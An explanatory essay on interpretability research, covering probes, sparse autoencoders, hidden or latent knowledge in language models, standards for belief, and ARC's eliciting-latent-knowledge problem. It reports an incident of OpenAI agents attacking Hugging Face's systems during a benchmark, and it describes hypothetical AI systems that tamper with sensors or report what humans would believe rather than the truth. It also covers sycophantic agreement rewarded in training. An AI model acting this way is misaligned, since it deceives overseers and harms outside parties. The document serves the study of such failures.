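# Information and Mechanisms Inside AI Systems That No One Has Examined, and Whether They Amount to Deception

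## What a trained model contains and why most of it is never read

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that take in text and produce more text, one piece at a time. A model's response to an input depends on billions of numbers that an automatic training process has set. Its developers can inspect every number but don't know what most of them contribute. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to find out, have shown that models compute a good deal that never appears in their answers. People disagree about whether models conceal these computations or researchers have simply not examined them yet.

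### How a mechanism arises that nobody wrote

Training works by repeated correction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. A program then computes the error, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The error is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. For each adjustable number in the model, an algorithm works out which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the number slightly that way. For a large model, this process repeats over trillions of words. Later stages of training use ratings of whole answers instead of the next-word error, but they adjust the numbers on the same principle.

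Developers write the training program, choose the training text and decide the network's structure. They do not write the steps by which the trained model gets from a question to an answer, and training produces no description of those steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that training succeeds whether or not developers understand the resulting model, and that in almost all cases they do not.

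With ordinary software, somebody once knew what each part was for, even if the notes have since been lost, but no such notes ever existed for a trained model. This difference matters when asking whether anything has been hidden. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are "sort of growing" these systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that creators and users routinely discover capabilities in a large model years after its training.

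### The parts, on one example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". That answer seems to depend on Texas, which neither the prompt nor the reply mentions, and the researchers wanted to know whether anything inside the model represented the state.

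Weights are the numbers that training sets. They are the same for every prompt, and whatever allows the model to connect Dallas with Texas is spread somewhere among them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights while it processes a particular input, so replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt changes the activations.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between token positions, so that results computed at "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. A feed-forward step then transforms the information at each position separately.

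The residual stream carries results from layer to layer. At each token position, it is a running sum. After layer n, its value is x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ, where x₀ is the token's starting vector and oᵢ is what layer i added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. If the model computes "Texas" in an early layer and uses it in a later one, the residual stream carries it between them.

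A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something describable. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that are active on text about Texas, and these were active on the Dallas prompt. Researchers look for patterns across many units (neurons) because a single one usually responds to several unrelated things. "Feature" here means the internal pattern, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the thing the pattern represents, which in this case is Texas.

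A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether the activations encode that a city is in Texas, a researcher would record them for a few thousand sentences about American cities, label each sentence by state, and fit a formula w·x + b whose sign separates Texas from everywhere else. If the formula works on new sentences, the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses it, and definitions of what a model knows differ on whether use is required.

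A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature in the list and nearly all of the a's are zero for any one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained lists of up to 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method with 30 million features across all layers. They put whatever the features failed to reproduce into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

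An intervention deliberately changes an activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features they found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because changing a pattern that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed the answer. It still doesn't fully explain the answer, because the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that runs alongside the two-step route.

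### The amount of material

A research team needed a 30-million-entry list to identify one unwritten word in one short sentence. Counting how much else a model contains requires public figures for its dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives them for Meta's Llama 3 models. The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 values wide. Its feed-forward steps use an internal vector of 28,672 values.

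| Quantity | Per token | For a 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream values (80 × 8,192) | 655,360 | 655 million |
| Feed-forward values (80 × 28,672) | 2,293,760 | 2.3 billion |
| Characters of English text | 3.94 | 3,940 |

The text would fill about a page and a half, but reading the residual-stream values the model computed from it, at one per second without sleeping, would take almost 21 years. At each step, the model outputs a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000, which can carry at most 17 bits of information (log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17). The model's design therefore leads it to compute far more than it puts into words, regardless of any motive.

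The 655 million numbers represent far fewer than 655 million separate facts. Activations are determined by the weights and the text, so anyone who has both can regenerate them. Successive layers also overlap heavily, because each residual-stream vector is the previous one plus an addition. The count is a poor guide to how much in the activations is worth finding.

The numbers also aren't sorted by meaning. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer network, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The neurons' results have to share those dimensions, with each result spread across many values, so a person who examined one of the 8,192 numbers on its own would usually learn nothing.

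### Three ways content goes unexamined

Content inside a model can remain unknown to the public because nobody looked at it, because people looked and could not interpret it, or because somebody understood it and did not publish. People often confuse these cases, but they have different implications for who, if anyone, is withholding something.

The most common case is almost certainly that no one has looked. Researchers study selected prompts, and Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are easy to define and study. Coverage has improved since they wrote, and Google DeepMind has trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of its Gemma 3 models. But the features these autoencoders find still have to be interpreted. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection impractical at current model sizes, and researchers now have language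 models write the feature descriptions, which no person may ever have checked.

Researchers sometimes look inside a model and fail to understand what they find. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by another group of Anthropic researchers, introduces a method that translates activations into lists of words, but in roughly the first third of the model's layers the lists were mostly noise. Researchers can also be confident in a wrong interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people inferred the meaning of an activation pattern from texts that triggered it strongly. They arrived at dramatically different meanings depending on which collection the texts came from. If they had used only one collection,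 they might have accepted whichever meaning it suggested as an explanation.

The remaining possibility, that somebody knows and has not said, is the hardest to assess from outside. Examining activations requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services generally lack. According to Axios, every leading AI company now has a team that studies how its own models work, and the companies, under very light federal regulation, decide for themselves when to report worrisome behaviour. Axios was describing behaviour, not internal features, but findings about features are probably not regulated more strictly. It is unknown how much the companies have understood and not disclosed, and if any of this amounts to concealment, it is concealment by the company.

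### Why developers rarely look

Most of a trained model is never read partly because of money. The first Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind built for its Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, Synced (2024) reported, and its makers saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor for Gemma 3, took about 110 petabytes of storage and over a trillion trained parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, though the trillion covers several tools for several models. Storing the residual stream alone of the 70-billion-weight Llama model for four billion tokens would take about 5.2 petabytes at two bytes per value. Each original Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on at least that many tokens.

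Interventions add to the computation needed, because each one typically requires running the model again. Testing 30 million features one at a time on a single prompt would take 30 million runs. Researchers use approximations that need less computation, and Sharkey and colleagues say these work well in practice but warn that a first-order estimate can miss the true effect. Human attention is also limited, even when the material is in plain English. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evidence included the agents' written reasoning, and according to Axios there was so much of it that the outside investigators had to delegate heavily to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Models produce far more activation data than written reasoning, and nobody can read activations unaided.

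Even with a bigger budget, researchers would still have to decide what to look for. A probe requires labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already defined, so it can only find what its user had in mind. Sparse autoencoders were designed to avoid this limit and partly do, but they return millions of candidates with no indication of which ones matter. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division into parts. In their view, different divisions suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, developers have not neglected to "read everything in the model", because that job is not well defined until somebody chooses a question.

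Barez and colleagues describe scoring outputs on unseen inputs as the default way to assess these systems, but this cannot identify the mechanism behind a correct answer. Suppose one model has memorised a sentence that links Dallas to Austin, and another gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. Both score full marks, and the difference shows only on a later question where the memorised sentence doesn't help. By then the model may be in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Computer Weekly, raises a similar concern about an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and how models perform in the world.

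A developer can currently train, test, sell and retire a model without anyone having examined more than a small fraction of its activations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was starting to get really hard and that the field would need new techniques, including interpretability.

These explanations attribute the gap to arithmetic, budgets and human choices. A model plays no part in a researcher's decision not to run a probe. But training adjusts weights according to scores on outputs, and an answer that leaves something out can score better than one that includes it. A model might therefore carry information that it cannot put into words, or that training has taught it to leave out. Someone who sees only the answers could not distinguish either case from content that nobody had thought to ask about. This leaves open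 when, if ever, the model itself causes the gap.

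## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

People who say that a model knows more than it says may mean that researchers can decode certain information from its activations, that the model uses this information, or that the model believes it. Each claim needs different evidence. Studies of "hidden knowledge" mostly show that information can be decoded, but readers often take them to show that a model believes one thing and says another.

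### Decodable, used and known

Information can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, even on argument structures missing from the probe's training data. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and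 perfect separation gives 1.

The model's activations carried information about whether the conclusion was valid, but the model always answered YES, so it did not use that information to choose its answer.

Researchers have to intervene in a model to show that it uses some information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read the positions of black and white tiles from its activations. When the researchers changed the activation pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

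"Latent knowledge" means information that a model encodes but does not express in its answers. In a stronger sense, the model must also use the information. In the Dallas example, Texas is latent in this stronger sense, because replacing it with California changed the answer.

A model can use information without believing it. For example, it could represent and use "there has been an earthquake" as a fact, a supposition, a goal or a fictional character's opinion. One way to deal with this is to define knowledge as something measurable, without reference to belief.

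### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by how well a score taken from the model ranks all the plausible answers to a question. The usual test is to ask the question and mark the reply, but the reply can change with the phrasing or with chance. One correct reply also doesn't show full knowledge, since a model that says "NYC" should recognise "New York City" as correct too.

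For a question q, they form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. A scoring function S gives each answer a number, and knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) ÷ (number of pairs)

The full definition averages K over all the ways of phrasing the question. If every pair is in the right order, K is 1 and the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to S.

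A scoring function is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external one, by a large enough margin to rule out noise.

One of the study's questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B for two correct answers and three wrong ones, which form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

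| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

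Ranking the answers by probability of generation puts "Volvo" above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but below "BMW", and puts "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 2/6. When the model judges each answer instead, K is 3/6, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counted as a failure. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly. The study's version includes a fourth wrong answer, "Stellantis", and its values are 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8.

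All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so anyone who read them as probabilities would reject every answer, including the correct ones. K is still 1, because the definition measures whether the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can meet it without being confident in any answer.

### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, all of which are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. The reference answer was missing from the samples in 64% of cases, so they added it by hand. Another language model marked the answers, and a human check of 1,080 verdicts put its accuracy above 99%.

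The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations on a question together with a candidate answer. The researchers compared it with three external scores: the model's probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of calling the answer correct when asked. The probe beat the best of these in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and the researchers don't know why.

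On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the sample also contained no other wording of the correct answer and the model's probability of generating the reference answer was under 1%.

These failures limit the gains from sampling more answers. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, so the probe would often have picked the right answer if the model had generated it.

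### Could the probe have supplied the knowledge?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might have learned the task itself instead of reading something the model had already computed. It is unlikely to have learned the facts from those examples. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, and for marriages they also made sure that no one asked about in training was the answer to a test question. A probe cannot learn whom a new person married from labels on other couples. Training the probe on 1,000 questions instead of 2,000 also made little difference.

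The probe could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like. Its positive examples were the model's own top answers, so it might have learned to recognise the answers the model is most likely to give. That can't fully explain its rankings, because some of the answers it ranked first are ones the model almost never gives. A more general cue, such as how well a company's name fits a kind of product, is harder to rule out.

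One way to test for such cues is to train a probe on a different model's activations. If it does as well as a probe on the model under study, the information is not specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a related task, predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones, so another model's activations can substitute for the target's. Among questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

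This suggests that much of what probes pick up is how hard a question is, which any capable model can register. For factual recall, they also pick up a modest amount of information specific to the model. This indirectly supports the findings of Gekhman and colleagues, who studied factual recall, but the 5% cannot be compared with their 40% because predicting success is a different task from ranking answers.

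Another objection is that both models and people find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. A person may fail to recall an author's name and still pick it from a list. The study partly controls for this by including an external score that comes from asking the model whether a given answer is correct. This score beat the other external scores in every setting, so recognition has an advantage, but the probe beat it too. The objection is stronger against the 9% result, which compares recognition by a probe with production by the model. That result is good evidence that the model failed to retrieve facts, but weaker evidence that it had the answer ready and said something else.

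The comparison also favours the probe, which had 2,000 labelled examples while the external scores had none. The researchers did not optimise their prompts, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. By their definition, an internal score must beat every possible external score, but they could test only three.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

Relying on labels is a serious limit if the aim is to learn things from a model that its users don't already know, a problem the Alignment Research Center calls eliciting latent knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

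They take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They record the model's activations on both. From each activation they subtract the average for its group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not themselves separate the texts. A probe then turns the two activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

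L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could minimise that term by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalises uncertainty. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. It reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. The formula doesn't determine whether a high or low output means "true", so the researchers reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

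Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, to mislead the models, had little effect on most of them, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it looked like a way to find out what a model knows when its answers are wrong.

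*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that the loss function cannot single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the left-hand term [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The other term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. A probe that detects only whether the number of letters is even therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, zero.

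They also proved that replacing p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. Given one solution, you can therefore construct another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way you like. These proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

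In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, many of the probes learned to tell perfectly which word had been added, though it had no bearing on the question, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probes may only have registered whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

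In another experiment, the example answers in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then predicted Alice's answer on company questions, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Contrast-consistent search also gave results close to those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use negation. Contrast-consistent search probably succeeded where truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the texts.

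The criticism applies less to probes trained with labels, which worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But labels record what people think is true, and nobody has an independent record of what the model thinks. Representing the views of many people also helps a model predict human writing, and any consistent set of opinions can pass a consistency test, whether or not the model shares them.

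### What later studies changed

By 2026, researchers had stronger evidence that probes can outperform a model's answers, but also simpler explanations for why. The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues is a clear case. The model answers YES if its score for YES minus its score for NO, called the margin, is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information reached the output. But the margin was above zero on every problem, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always answered YES.

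The researchers subtracted one fixed number, chosen using other argument structures, from every margin, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins in the same way. Anyone who could see the output probabilities could have recovered most of the "hidden" verdicts without examining the model's internals. The probe's remaining advantage in AUC was 0.076 for this model, 0.010 for a version with 4 billion weights and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues call this remainder "concealed", but they mean only that the margin does not capture it, and they have no evidence that anything acted to hide it.

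The researchers also tested whether their probes would detect a signal where none existed. The model had to follow moves on a grid and judge whether a stated final position was correct. On paths of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was 0.58, close to guessing, which makes it less likely that the high AUC for logic came from the method. The probes were less useful when models wrote their own conclusions, because ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well. Some earlier studies of written answers may therefore have detected only what a careful reader could see in the text.

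Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That does not follow for Gekhman and colleagues, because a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap they found. Their measure, K, depends only on rankings, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking. One of their external scores, the probability of judging an answer correct, is also a direct function of a margin between two options. The tasks differ too, since one model checked a conclusion against premises in the prompt while the others recalled obscure facts. Neither study used a model with more than 9 billion weights, and the shrinking gap in the logic experiment is a reason not to assume the results carry over to much larger models.

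Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, including Gekhman, offer another explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia using only prompts and replies. They say a model encodes a fact if it can usually reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the original article. It knows the fact if it can usually answer all four of their questions about it, two phrasings in each direction. A model might complete an article about Oasis with the name of the club where the band first played, but fail to say which band first played there.

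GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning let them recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If so, some of the gap in the ranking study exists because nobody had found the right prompt. The encoding test gives the model far more help than an ordinary question does, typically about 100 words of the source article, but the researchers selected facts that are not easy to guess from the article.

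A smaller study weakly supports the same conclusion. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, trained probes to predict success from activations recorded just before three models began to reply. In some settings the probes beat chance even where accuracy had fallen. Each setting had only 200 questions, though, and several probes did much better on their training data than on new questions.

### What it would take to call it belief

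Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Many philosophical accounts infer beliefs from behaviour, so they do not require an internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because a language model's behaviour is limited and its activations are easy to inspect.

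Accuracy means that what a researcher decodes from a model should usually be true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise, the decoded information could not help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone can't identify belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in any usable dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had been tracking something that matched truth only in the original sentences.

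Coherence means that a belief should stay the same when reworded and be consistent with logically related beliefs. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing where the cup is. However, contrast-consistent search showed that many things other than belief are coherent, including what most people in some group think.

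Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on, say, job applicants. Researchers include this condition partly for convenience, since a model could track truth differently in each domain. Some evidence suggests that current models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false statements could differ between sentences about cities and their negations.

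Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by altering the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checking whether the model's judgment of the statement changed. Such a test is simple for grammar. If a researcher edits the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". The right prediction is less clear for belief, because true beliefs help both a model that is trying to inform and one that is trying to deceive, but lead them to make opposite statements.

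Chalmers notes that most interpretability methods find concepts, and a set of concepts is not a belief. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model takes the statement as true, wants it to be true or is only supposing it. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which would describe a model's attitudes to whole statements. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". Credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

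According to Chalmers, theories of what mental states represent usually appeal to information, use or both. A state represents whatever it reliably varies with under an information principle, and whatever it helps the system deal with under a use principle. Probes provide evidence of information and interventions provide evidence of use, so a good case for belief would normally need both kinds of evidence.

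No current method can produce a thought log. A probe covers only one statement and does not obviously extend to goals, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than statements. A model's written reasoning does consist of statements, but it is often incomplete or inaccurate. A complete log would also be impossible in principle, since anything that believes p arguably believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes. He replies to critics who deny that AI systems have beliefs at all that a broader notion of belief, which requires no mind, would be enough for most purposes.

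### Applying the conditions

None of the main results meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

| Condition | Label-free probes of Burns and colleagues | Answer rankings of Gekhman and colleagues | Logic problems of Villuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% on average | Better than three external scores | AUC of 0.96 |
| Coherence | Unreliable on negated sentences | One phrasing per question, no related facts | Separates conclusions from their negations, partly by plausibility |
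| Uniformity | Some transfer between tasks | Four types of fact, all in the training data | New argument structures, same collection |
| Use | No intervention | No intervention | No intervention |

In the coherence entry for the logic problems, the probe separated true conclusions from negated ones with an AUC of 0.994, but a probe without access to the premises reached 0.933. Negated sentences often sound odd, so the high AUC is mostly not evidence of reasoning. The best evidence comes from pairs that use the same words, such as "A depends on B" and "B depends on A", where the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

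The lack of interventions is the bigger problem. Researchers have found models using information they leave out of their answers, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt, but Texas is an ordinary intermediate step and the answer is correct. In the studies where a probe decodes information that conflicts with the model's answer, nobody has shown that the model uses that information. The most striking claim, that a model believes one answer and gives another, requires evidence that the same piece of information both conflicts with the answer and is used by the model.

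Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgements active at a given moment, which would be in its activations. The probe in the ranking study read activations that the model computed after researchers had given it both the question and a candidate answer. The probe's success on "Volvo Buses" suggests that the weights contain something about who makes the B58, but it does not show that "Volvo Buses" was active in the model when it replied "BMW". A person who fails to recall a name but then recognises it on a list hasn't withheld it, and the ranking study gives no reason to describe the model differently.

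Villuri and colleagues tested the version of the 0.6-billion-weight model that had only learned to predict text. It already answered YES to nearly everything, and its margins were 2.6 standard deviations too high. The constant YES in the logic experiment therefore did not come from training the model to please people either.

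## How training can teach a model not to report what it knows

Training makes a model less likely to say something if the scorer marks it wrong when it is true, or if a rule penalises mentioning it. The information may still remain inside the model and keep affecting what it does. Some gaps between what models represent and what they report arose this way, though the constant YES in the logic experiment did not.

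Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), before researchers had good examples of it. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend.

### The SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system operates them.

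The central part of that system is a predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the footage that would follow if the vault carried them out. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage would get a high rating, and carries out that sequence.

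Some plans would produce good footage without protecting the diamond. They could replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the search would accept them as readily as a plan that stopped the robber. People can't catch this by reading the plans, which are too complicated to follow. They could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues expect sufficiently sophisticated plans to defeat those too, and think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than one's own security system can fool them.

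The predictor must still represent the tampering somehow, or it could not correctly predict what the camera would show once the picture no longer matched the room. This would be latent knowledge in the stronger sense, since the predictor uses it to produce its output. Christiano and colleagues propose to extract this knowledge with a reporter, an added part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

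The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, which people can supply only when they understand what happened. The obvious approach is to let a weaker AI run the vault, because people can follow its plans and easily see any tampering it attempts. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer truthfully about the hard ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

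A reporter can get every easy case right in at least two ways. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms and answers from the result. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Once some variables have been observed, the network gives the probability of each of the others. Let z be the predictor's internal variables, v the footage (including the predicted part) and a the actions. The direct translator answers from T(z), where T translates the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator answers from H(v, a), where H is the inference the person would make.

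Training compares the reporter's answers with the person's. In easy cases the person infers the truth, so T(z) and H(v, a) lead to the same answer, and both reporters have the same error. The reporters' answers differ only when the footage would mislead a person.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
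| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it after crudely covering the lens with a photograph | The edges of a photograph | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering that no one could notice | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the top three rows correctly. They would label the bottom row "Yes", so adding it to the training data would reward the wrong reporter.

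### Which reporter training would find

Christiano and colleagues worry even when the two reporters score equally, because nothing in the training data then favours the truthful one. Mistakes in the data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 of them wrong, and each reporter gives 99% probability to its chosen answer. If the error for each case is −log p, where p is the probability given to the label, an answer that matches the label adds about 0.01 to the total and one that contradicts it adds about 4.6. The human simulator makes the same 10 mistakes as the people, so its total error is about 10. The direct translator contradicts those 10 labels, so its total is about 56. Training would favour the human simulator even though the direct translator was right every time.

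*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to hope that a model will learn to tell the truth even when its judge makes mistakes. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and reproducing all of the judge's mistakes may be more complicated than telling the truth. Earlier experiments gave this some support, since strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Harris and colleagues don't fully rely on this argument because they expect systematic errors to survive, especially where a simple habit, such as agreeing with the user, earns a good score across many examples.

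The paper's small experiment shows how this can happen with facts as simple as one-digit sums. A model with 7 billion weights had to judge whether a user's answer to a sum was correct. When the user was wrong, correcting the user earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from one example to the next. If the values of s were spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earned as many points on average as correcting it. The model approved 47.4% of wrong answers before this training and 47.9% after it, so the flawed reward preserved a tendency the model already had.

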